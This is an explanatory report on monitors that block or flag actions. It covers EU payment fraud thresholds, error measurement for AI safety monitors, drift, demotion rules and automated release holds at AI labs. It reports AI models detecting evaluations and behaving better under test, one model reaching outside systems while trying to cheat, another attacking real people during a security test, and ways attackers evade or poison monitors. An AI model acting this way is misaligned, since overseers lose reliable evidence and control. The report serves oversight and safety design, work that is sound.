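European law lets a payment provider's monitor waive an identity check, but only while the provider's fraud rate stays low. The check is strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. A regulation that has applied since 2019, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, lets a provider skip it for an online payment that its monitor rates as low risk. The larger the payment, the lower the provider's fraud rate has to be:

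| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, card payments | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The monitor must also detect no suspicious signs in the payment, such as malware, unusual spending or an abnormal location. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, measured over 90 days. The rate includes payments that went through the identity check, and fraud counts even if the provider recovered the money.

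The European Banking Authority's Q&A on these rules, *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, confirms that the rate covers payments of every size. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10 percent can therefore skip the check for payments of up to €100, but not for €200 payments, however little fraud it has among payments of that size.

A provider whose rate goes above a limit must report this to its regulator immediately and explain how it will lower the rate. If the rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that size range. It can start again after one quarter at or below the limit, but must first notify the regulator and provide evidence. The limits rise as payments get smaller, so a provider can lose the exemption for €250 payments and keep it for €100 ones.

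Regulators can enforce this rule because fraud among completed payments eventually comes to light. But the rule limits only missed fraud, not wrongly refused payments. The EBA's *Guidelines on fraud reporting under PSD2* cover payments that providers have "initiated and executed", and a blocked payment is never executed. A provider could therefore meet the limit by refusing many good payments. Suppose it handles €1 billion of card payments, with €1.2 million of fraud, a rate of 0.12 percent. If it refuses the riskiest €10 million, which contain €610,000 of fraud, its rate falls just below 0.06 percent, and it can skip the check for payments of up to €250. But it has refused about €15 of good payments for every €1 of fraud. Also requiring a holdout estimate of precision would reveal how many of the refused payments were good.

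The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) still allows an exemption based on risk. Within a year of the regulation's entry into force, the EBA must draft technical standards that set the conditions for the exemption and the method of calculating fraud rates, so the limits in the table could change. The text also makes providers that fail to monitor a payment liable for the customer's loss. Its article on fraud statistics covers refunds that providers gave and refused, but not legitimate payments that they blocked.

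*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on both laws by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. In early November the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, although the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The current limits will therefore probably last until at least autumn 2028.

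### When nothing harmful can be let through

A payment company can test its monitor by releasing some blocked payments, because it can put a price on the resulting fraud. An AI laboratory can't run the same test by answering 1 in 100 blocked requests for help with a biological weapon. Even if it did, it probably wouldn't learn which requests were dangerous, because nobody would report the misuse of an answer the way a cardholder might dispute a fraudulent payment two months later.

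The laboratory still has the text of each blocked request, and experts can read a random sample. They can also read the answer the model would have given, if the laboratory generates it out of users' view. The sample should include some requests that the monitor allowed, and the experts shouldn't know which requests it blocked, to avoid automation bias. If the laboratory samples requests with some scores more heavily than others, it can correct for this with the same inverse weights that a payment company uses.

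Expert review can measure whether the blocks follow the laboratory's policy, but it can't establish what the person asking would have done, because a student and a poisoner can send the same question. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a treatment decision prevents anyone from seeing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for such patients, but evaluates those patients separately from the ones whose outcome is certain. A laboratory should likewise avoid mixing expert opinions and known answers in one accuracy figure. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistent judgements to help fill in missing outcomes. This is sensible unless the experts all make the same mistake, which could easily happen if the people who wrote the monitor's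 rules also review its blocks.

Experts can also check allowed requests for misses, but this is very difficult when harm is rare. Suppose the monitor allows 10 million requests a month and experts can read 1,000 of them. They read 500 of the 5,000 that scored closest to the threshold, and 500 of the rest. If they find 20 harmful requests in the first group, each represents ten, so about 200 got through there. If they find none in the second group, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of harmful requests is 0.6 percent, so the monitor could still have missed about 60,000 in that group.

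The laboratory can get better evidence about misses by planting requests it knows are harmful in live traffic. It sends them from accounts it controls, so nobody else sees a reply if the monitor fails. By the 3/n rule, a monitor that catches all of 300 planted requests probably misses less than 1 percent of requests like those. Planted requests can also reveal faults that offline tests don't, such as a monitor that has silently stopped checking one kind of file. But they measure only misses that somebody thought to test for, and they can't show how common each kind of attack is among real users. Planting harmless requests can reveal wrong blocks, with the same limits.

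For a coding agent, the operator can delay a blocked command and run it in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the workspace like the one Wu and colleagues built. If the command deletes nothing important there, the block may have been wrong. This test loses no real files, so the operator can run it on every block instead of 1 in 100. But a sandbox can't show whether the user had authorised a deletion, or what would have happened outside the copy, such as somebody acting on an email the command sent. Malicious code may also hide its effects in a sandbox. For a blocked question about weapons, the equivalent test shows what the model would have written, but not whether the answer would have helped anyone build a weapon.

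A laboratory can still use a real holdout for the least dangerous requests it blocks. If experts agree that a group of blocked questions, such as coursework on cell biology, couldn't lead to serious harm, the laboratory can answer a random sample of them and see what users ask next. This would give it direct evidence about wrong blocks in that group, but it would have to rely on weaker evidence for more dangerous subjects, such as virology.

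## When should a blocking monitor be returned to advice?

A monitor that was once accurate enough to be allowed to block may not stay that accurate, even if its code hasn't changed. Its accuracy can drift because the traffic changes, the operator changes what counts as harmful, attackers adapt, or a new version replaces the system it monitors.

Traffic can change without any attacker. If a monitor was tuned on programmers' commands and a company's accountants start using the same agent, the monitor will receive commands unlike those it was tuned on. It may then block the accountants every January when they clear out last year's ledgers.

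The rules can also change while the traffic stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added a rule that an AI assistant breaks the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two of the three safety classifiers in the study had never learned such a rule, and on one set of conversations they caught about 12 percentage points fewer of these violations than of the kinds they had learned. A classifier that reads the written rules along with each case may handle new rules better. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes one that did about as well on rules added in a second round of training as on the original ones, although it missed about half of the harmful responses under both sets of rules.

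Attackers have the strongest reason to change what they do. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreak attempts and tested it on later ones. Its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent in nine months. The attempts date from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so people trying to evade it could have raised the miss rate further. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut the miss rate from 4 to 0.3 percent at a fixed false positive rate. But this doesn't work against a completely new kind of attack, which the detector may label harmless and then learn to allow.

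A new style of attack can increase wrong blocks too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. By June, the company had found 15 new kinds of threat to cover. The original version caught only 43 percent of harmful requests about gambling. Among role-play requests, it caught 97 percent of the harmful ones but also flagged 67 percent of the harmless ones.

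Some detectors stay accurate much longer than others, so an operator can't return every blocking monitor to advice on the same schedule. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that detectors of web addresses generated by malware get much worse within one or two years, even those trained on 2023 data. By contrast, a detector of scam web pages in *PP3D* (2025) still caught 97.8 percent of scams collected well after its training, with 1 percent false positives. Perhaps scam pages change less because they still have to persuade a person, while malware can use almost any address.

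### When a new model replaces the old one

For AI monitors, the most important cause of drift is usually a new version of the monitored model. Laboratories release models every few months, and a monitor's accuracy on one model may not hold for the next. A new coding agent may write different commands, work longer without help, or find approaches that the old one never tried.

Some monitors also depend on the model's internal workings. The probe in Anthropic's newer filter, for example, reads numbers that the model computes as it writes, and these can change even when the model's answers look the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether probes still work after such changes. Duan trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and retested the probes without retraining them. Duan considered a drop large if AUROC, which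 measures how well a monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, fell by at least 0.05.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in only 1 to 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused a large drop in 43 to 54 percent. The probe's task mattered as well. Across all the updates, probes for private information had a large drop in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. Because the information was still in the model and had only moved, Duan could repair every failed probe in a follow-up test by realigning the new model's internal numbers with the old model's, without any new labels.

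Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They added artificial noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. The AUROC of a classifier that read these embeddings fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, while its average confidence fell by only 14 percent. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as tiny, but their formula for random noise adds it separately to each of about 900 numbers, so the total would shift an embedding by roughly 60 percent of its length. The real updates in Duan's tests did much less damage, with a typical fall of 0.04 to 0.06 after fine-tuning. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a classifier's confidence as evidence that it works.

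Sahoo and colleagues want developers to retrain classifiers after every model update. Duan's results support an approach that takes less work: retesting after every update and repairing only the monitors that fail. Permission to block should therefore specify the versions of both the model and the monitor, and expire when either changes. The operator should finish the new tests before releasing an updated model, which would otherwise start work with a monitor that can only flag.

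### What each signal can miss

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95 to 80 percent without any error signal until someone supplies the correct answers. Operators therefore have to rely on several indirect signals to tell when a monitor has become less accurate.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
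|---|---|---|
| Block rate | A flood of blocks, or a monitor that has stopped working | Harm that the monitor lets through |
| Distribution of scores | Unfamiliar traffic | New harm that scores like ordinary work |
| Replay of a fixed test set | Faults in an updated monitor | Anything that isn't in the set |
| Overrides by users | Wrong blocks | Misses, and users who give up |
| Fresh expert labels | Wrong blocks, and misses near the threshold | Rare misses with low scores |
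| New red-teaming | Ways past the monitor | How often real attackers use them |

Replay is especially easy to misread after a model update. If the test set consists of commands the old agent wrote, a monitor that reads only commands will score the same as before, whatever the new agent does. The operator has to give the new agent the same tasks and collect the commands it writes. Even then, an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it does in live use.

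How often users override blocks is also poor evidence on its own. Overrides may rise because the monitor has started to block harmless work, or because users now dismiss its blocks without reading them. They may fall because the blocks have improved, or because annoyed users have switched the monitor off.

Leong tested an alarm that compares a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample. It detected 87 percent of changes, but most of the changes were from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which are easier to notice than a few new attacks in normal traffic. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the alarm.

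Sandoval and Topcu used a more direct signal, a small probe that estimates how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to be wrong. They gradually mixed ten unfamiliar kinds of content, much of it harmful, into recorded traffic, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs. But in the median run, the new content made up 11.5 percent of traffic when the alarm went off. If harmful actions are 1 in 10,000, they could become a hundred times as common without reaching that level. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new content.

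Averages can hide a change that affects one group. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that a measure of change in the overall text could miss a shift in abuse aimed at people's identity. Its system tracks seven measures and responds if any of them passes its limit. That catches more kinds of drift, but each measure adds false alarms. If each gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days, independently of the others, the operator will get one about every two weeks.

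### Setting an alarm on the flag rate

Suppose a monitor checks a million agent actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. It normally flags 500, of which 90 are harmful and 410 are harmless. If the flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √500, or 22. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at about 567 flags, would go off by chance roughly once every two years. At two standard deviations, or 545 flags, it would go off by chance about every six weeks.

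Flags often arrive in bursts, because an agent retries a blocked command or one user runs the same script all day. If every incident produces four flags, the standard deviation doubles to 45, and an alarm at 567 would go off by chance about twice a month. The operator should count incidents instead of flags, or set the limit from the variation in its own records.

A daily alarm is slow to detect a small but lasting rise. If the average rises by 30 flags a day, the count has only about a 1 in 20 chance of passing the alarm threshold of 567 on any given day. A weekly alarm, also set at three standard deviations, has about a 70 percent chance of going off in the first week.

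The operator also needs an alarm for too few flags, set here at about 433, because a sudden fall may mean the monitor has stopped working. Leong found that OpenAI's o3 returned no valid safety scores in 100 attempts when its answers were limited to 16 tokens, because its hidden reasoning used them up. Software that treats an empty answer as "safe" would then let everything through.

Neither alarm reliably detects a rising miss rate. Suppose attackers find a way past the monitor, so it catches 40 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 90. The miss rate rises from 10 to 60 percent, but the flag count only falls from 500 to 450, which is within the normal range. If attackers instead add 60 new harmful actions a day and the monitor misses them all, the flag count doesn't change.

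Reading a random sample of flags would reveal the fall in catches. The share of flags that are correct drops from 18 to 9 percent, so a sample of 300 would contain about 27 harmful actions instead of 54, and chance can't plausibly explain that difference. At half a minute per flag, reading the sample takes two and a half hours. The sample wouldn't reveal the 60 added attacks, because none of them produces a flag. To find those, the operator needs new red-teaming, planted cases, and expert checks of actions that the monitor allowed.

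### Does the monitor still deserve to block?

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the monitor should stop blocking. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrong block, the 40 harmful actions that the monitor still catches each day justify up to 3,960 wrong blocks. It makes only 410, so taking away its power to block would cause more harm. If a miss is only ten times as bad, 40 catches justify only 400 wrong blocks, so at 410 the monitor is now slightly too inaccurate to be allowed to block.

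Too many wrong blocks are a reason to return a monitor to flagging, but doing so would not help a monitor that misses too much to catch more. Once a monitor has taken over from human reviewers, the actions it allows run unchecked. If it misses too many that it should have blocked, the operator usually needs to bring people back to check the actions it would allow, or at least the dangerous kinds, while the monitor continues to block the actions it catches.

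Like the conditions for each stage of promotion, the demotion rule should be in writing before the monitor starts to block. For deletions, where this operator thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the rule might be:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Fewer than 9 percent of a random sample of 300 blocks stopped something harmful |
| Who may act | The engineer on duty, alone and at any hour |
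| What the monitor loses | The power to block deletions, but not data leaks |
| What happens to flagged deletions | They wait for the user, or in unattended runs the agent moves the files to a recovery folder |
| What restores the power | Two weeks in shadow mode with at least 15 percent of flags correct, no rise in misses on new test cases, and approval from someone outside the team |

Whether a flagged action should go through or wait depends on the harm it could do. An edit that is easy to undo can go through, but a command that sends customer data to an outside address should wait. The rule must also cover nights and weekends, when there may be nobody to answer.

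The threshold for restoring a monitor's power to block should be higher than the threshold for removing it. Suppose a monitor's true precision is 9 percent and the operator uses 9 percent for both thresholds. The precision measured in a weekly sample of 300 flags would fall above or below 9 percent by chance, and the monitor would gain or lose its power about 26 times a year. If the operator requires 15 percent before restoring it, the same monitor has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing in any week.

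Another reason for a higher bar is that a monitor's score often improves after a bad week even if nobody has fixed the monitor. An unlucky sample can trigger demotion, and the next sample will probably be closer to the monitor's usual performance. The operator should therefore ask what went wrong and how it was repaired, as well as asking for a better score.

In Sandoval and Topcu's tests, an alarm led to new labels and an update to the small probe that corrects the classifier's verdicts. They accepted the update only if, on cases held back from training, its rates of catches and wrong blocks both stayed within five percentage points of the original standard. The update passed in 79 of 100 episodes, and the other 21 needed the slower step of retraining the classifier. But only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more than the old probe.

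They also reset what counted as normal traffic after each repair. When they ran several attack campaigns in a row, two of the later ones set off no alarm, because normal traffic already included so much of the earlier attacks. An operator should keep the original standard and compare each new version with both the original and the previous one.

Ming and colleagues' rule for updates has a similar weakness. A new version can go live if its F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and no more than five points below the current version's score on any earlier threat. Six updates could in principle lower the score on an old threat by 30 points without breaking the rule. That didn't happen in practice. The score on attacks written in classical Chinese, the first threat they added, was still 96 after five more updates.

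### When demotion is itself dangerous

An operator can return a blocking monitor to advice only if there are enough people to review its flags. In the spring of 2020, YouTube removed about 125,000 videos a day. Checking each for half a minute would have taken 130 people working eight hours a day, and real reviews take longer. If a platform has dismissed its reviewers, a monitor that only flags will record problems without anyone acting on them. An operator should therefore keep enough trained reviewers to cover the most harmful cases, and have them regularly practise on a sample of the monitor's decisions.

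Demotion is also risky during an attack, and attackers may try to cause it. They could send thousands of harmless actions that look dangerous, so that most blocks are wrong and the demotion rule takes effect, and then send the harmful ones. A person should check for this before an automatic trigger removes any important block. Similarly, Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of each update to make their system harder to poison with bad examples.

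Narrowing the monitor's scope is the best response when its errors are concentrated in one kind of action. If the monitor wrongly blocks accountants' deletions but still judges network requests well, it can stop blocking those deletions and continue to block network requests. This is less useful against attackers, who can switch to actions the monitor no longer blocks.

Raising the threshold reduces wrong blocks everywhere, but it's the wrong response to a rise in misses. It also relies on high scores still indicating more danger than low ones. After an update like the worst ones in Duan's tests, the scores may no longer rank cases usefully, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix.

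Pausing the monitored system prevents further harm when neither the monitor nor a person can check it, but it stops all useful work. Suppose there are 60 misses a day and each wastes 495 minutes of colleagues' time, or 495 hours in total. If a pause makes each of 1,000 programmers lose an hour a day, it does about twice as much harm as the misses. The pause may still be well worth it if the misses could expose a hospital's patient records. A welfare agency should pay doubtful claims and check them later, because pausing the system would stop everybody's payments. When a new model version has caused the drift, the operator can often avoid all of these harms by going back to the old version until the monitor passes its tests.

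### Which updates need fresh approval?

A monitor that needed new approval to block after every small update would fall behind its attackers. But if updates never needed approval, the monitor in use could soon have little in common with the one that passed the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads scans. Its solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make. Once the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

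The 2024 and current 2025 versions of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* both divide a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, including the pass marks. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it allows the FDA to approve such plans.

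A plan can cover retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, or scans from a new make of machine. The updates must keep the device within its intended use. If an update fails its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. Changing the plan itself generally needs a new application too, so a manufacturer can't lower a pass mark after a disappointing result. The FDA also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and what each update changed.

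An operator could write a similar plan for a monitor that blocks deletions:

| Change | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new examples of deletions | No, if it passes the agreed tests |
| Moving the threshold within an agreed range | No, if wrong blocks and misses stay within their limits |
| Reading a new log format | No, if verdicts on matched cases stay the same |
| Blocking payments as well as deletions | Yes |
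| Removing users' ability to override a block | Yes |
| Lowering a pass mark | Yes |

It is harder to decide how to treat a new version of the coding agent, because the monitor hasn't changed. The closest medical comparison is a new scanner that sends images to the same software. The plan could cover a quantised copy of the agent with a short retest, and a fine-tuned one with a full retest on tasks the new version has carried out. A new generation of agent with abilities the old one lacked should need fresh approval, since nobody could have written tests for them in advance.

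## Should an automated check be able to stop the release of an AI model?

Before a laboratory releases a new model, it runs a long series of automated tests. These measure what the model can do, such as whether it can plan how to obtain a dangerous virus, and how it behaves, such as whether it cheats when a task is hard. People usually read the scores and then decide whether to release the model, so the tests are an advisory monitor. A laboratory could make the tests binding by having a bad score automatically block the release until a named person lifts the block.

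An operator can learn a monitor's error rates when agents take 100,000 actions a day, but a laboratory that releases ten models a year makes only 30 release decisions in three years. Even if an automated check never wrongly held a safe model in that time, its false positive rate could be about 10 percent by the 3/n rule. One laboratory's models also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. The laboratory would know almost nothing about the check's miss rate, since perhaps none of the 30 models was dangerous.

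Wrongly releasing a model or wrongly holding it back can also do far more harm than wrongly blocking a command. A dangerous model could help someone build a weapon, and if the laboratory has published the numbers that make up the model, it can't take them back. If a useful model is wrongly held back, customers can't use it and the laboratory may lose its lead over a competitor.

But a release can usually wait a few days, so people have time to review the result of the check. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as a three-day delay for review. If the reviewers judge correctly, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.1 percent. Laboratories already have people review major releases, though, so an automatic hold helps only if those people might otherwise overlook a bad result or give in to pressure to ignore it.

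### What a bad score leads to now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, shows how the company uses such scores:

| Check | Line | Result | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Treated the model as able to help make known weapons |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 | The same |
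| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All criteria met for 1 of 10 | Plans to drop the test |
| Simulated influence campaign | Second tier for harmful manipulation | Within that tier's range | Called the result inconclusive |
| Speed of the company's AI research | A sustained doubling because of AI | Not observed | Judged the threshold not crossed |

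The high virology scores led to safeguards instead of a hold on the release. If a model might help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic requires filters on the model's answers and protections such as vetted access and security against theft. The company already had these in place from earlier models.

A higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on people who had worked with the model. None of the experts rated it equal to a world-leading specialist, and testers found that it rarely had new ideas. Anthropic decided the model was below the threshold but still applied the wider biology safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5.

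No score in the table could block the release by itself. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. They need both bodies' approval of the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy requires outside review in some cases, but the reviewers can only publish their criticisms, not stop a release.

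The policy is less strict about models that only Anthropic's staff use. Once the company decides that such a model poses significant extra risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use during that time. An automatic hold would therefore have to apply before internal use as well as before release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, in which the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing and whether the model noticed tests or deliberately did badly on them. A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal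 judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a high score on an automated test led to a deeper study. An internal safety group then made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. A model at the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needed them during development. People decided whether a model had reached either level and whether its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards after the model reached "Critical" for cybersecurity.

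### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to an automatic hold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

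In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argues in its new policy that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its promise.

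The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions depend on competitors, so no test result can trigger a delay by itself.

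The argument about competitors is a reasonable objection to a pause that could last a year, but a much weaker one to a hold that a named person can lift the same afternoon by writing down why the result is acceptable.

### What a hold would add

Suppose an AI model's score on a virology test crosses the preset limit two days before launch. If the test is advisory, the launch goes ahead unless somebody objects, and that person has to ask colleagues to cancel an announcement that customers and investors expect. If the test can block the release, the launch stops unless a named person approves it. The same people have the same information in both cases, but when the test can block the release, staying silent delays the launch instead of allowing it.

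A hold also leaves a record of who overrode it and why. Anthropic called its influence-campaign result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, and the company published the score and its reasoning, but a less open company could leave out an awkward result. With an automatic hold, somebody would have to sign an explanation before the release, and an outside reviewer could read it later. If the same people lifted nine holds in ten over several years, the reviewer could investigate whether the tests were too sensitive or the people too lenient.

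To make a hold automatic, the laboratory also has to say in advance what counts as a bad result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic didn't do this for its next biology threshold when it released the 5.2 models in November. He also disagrees with its decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic's September test was a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which may not be quite the same thing. If the two were equivalent, a rule based on METR's central estimate would have allowed the release, and one based on the upper end would have held it. The laboratory should choose between those rules before it knows the estimate.

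Commercial pressure can still lead a company to remove an automatic hold from its policy. At Anthropic, removing it would require the board's approval and an entry in a public list of changes. Changing the policy is harder than ignoring a score, but the February revision shows that it isn't very hard.

### Noisy tests and movable lines

An automatic hold would often stop safe models. If a laboratory runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models, 64 percent of safe models will fail at least one check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests. Broader testing helps find dangers, but it would also cause more mistaken holds if every test could hold a release.

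Small changes to a test can affect its result as much as changes to the model. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions, Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, but a release hold with a threshold of 0.57 would have switched from one model to the other.

A faulty test can also make a dangerous model look safe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once set up a test of hacking ability incorrectly, so no model could solve it and any model would have scored low. While trying to cheat, one model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. A check based only on the final score would have missed this behavior.

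People who want a launch to go ahead can also influence the score, for example by rerunning the test. Suppose a model's true score on a virology task is 0.81, the limit is 0.80, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The model has about a 37 percent chance of scoring below the limit on any one run, but about a 75 percent chance of doing so at least once in three. The rule therefore has to fix in advance the number of runs and how to combine their scores.

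AI companies sometimes have good reasons to drop a test. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a real organism. But a company could give the same sort of reason for dropping a test that its next model was about to fail, so someone outside the team launching the model should approve any change to the tests or their limits.

The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. Once a check can stop a release, people may treat a pass as permission, and if something then goes wrong, everyone can blame the score. Automation bias makes this more likely. A laboratory can reduce the problem by letting the check hold a release but not approve one. Someone would still have to approve a model that passed every test, and would be as responsible for that decision as someone who overrode a failure.

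### Release gates in ordinary software

Programmers have worked with automatic holds for years. When someone proposes a change to a program, a server builds the new version and runs the tests. If a required test fails, the system won't add the change to the main copy of the code. An administrator can often override the block, and the system can record who did.

This works well because programmers can usually find out quickly whether a failure is real. They can rerun a test in minutes, and a team that makes dozens of changes a day soon learns which tests fail at random. Many programmers still rerun an unreliable test until it passes, which is the same trick as running the virology task three times.

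A failed software test also usually points to something the programmer can repair, whereas a high virology score means the model has become good at something dangerous. The laboratory may need weeks to improve the safeguards around the model or to decide that they are already sufficient. If it copied the software gate exactly, it would have a rule for stopping a release but no clear rule for resuming it. Laboratories should write down, for each check, what evidence would justify lifting the hold and who may lift it.

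Ordinary software rarely behaves differently because someone is testing it. The best-known exception is the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of episodes, according to a Chinese technology news page's account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

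In 96 percent of episodes, the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. This figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model has such thoughts while working for customers. Even if a model wondered about tests all the time, that would not be a problem for a release check as long as the model always behaved the same way.

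Another figure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that read the model's internal workings and an AI judge then scored each transcript. In 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

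In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used one artificial environment, so peralice calls the results very tentative. At these rates, if the limit for release were 10 percent, Fable 5.2 would pass only when told about the test.

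An example shows how much this weakens a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose 1 in 10 new models is unsafe. Safe models pass the tests 95 percent of the time, and unsafe models that don't recognise the tests pass 20 percent of the time. If unsafe models recognise none of the tests, a model that passes has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. If they recognise half of the tests and always behave well in those, the chance rises to 6.6 percent. If they recognise every test, the chance is about 10 percent, roughly what it was before testing.

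A failed test is still useful evidence. In the same example, if unsafe models recognise half the tests, a model that fails has a 47 percent chance of being unsafe. This is another reason to let an automated check hold a release but not approve one.

A laboratory has good reason not to dismiss a failure on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during an AISI security test in July. In simulated repeats, the model often decided on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the setting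 is simulated.

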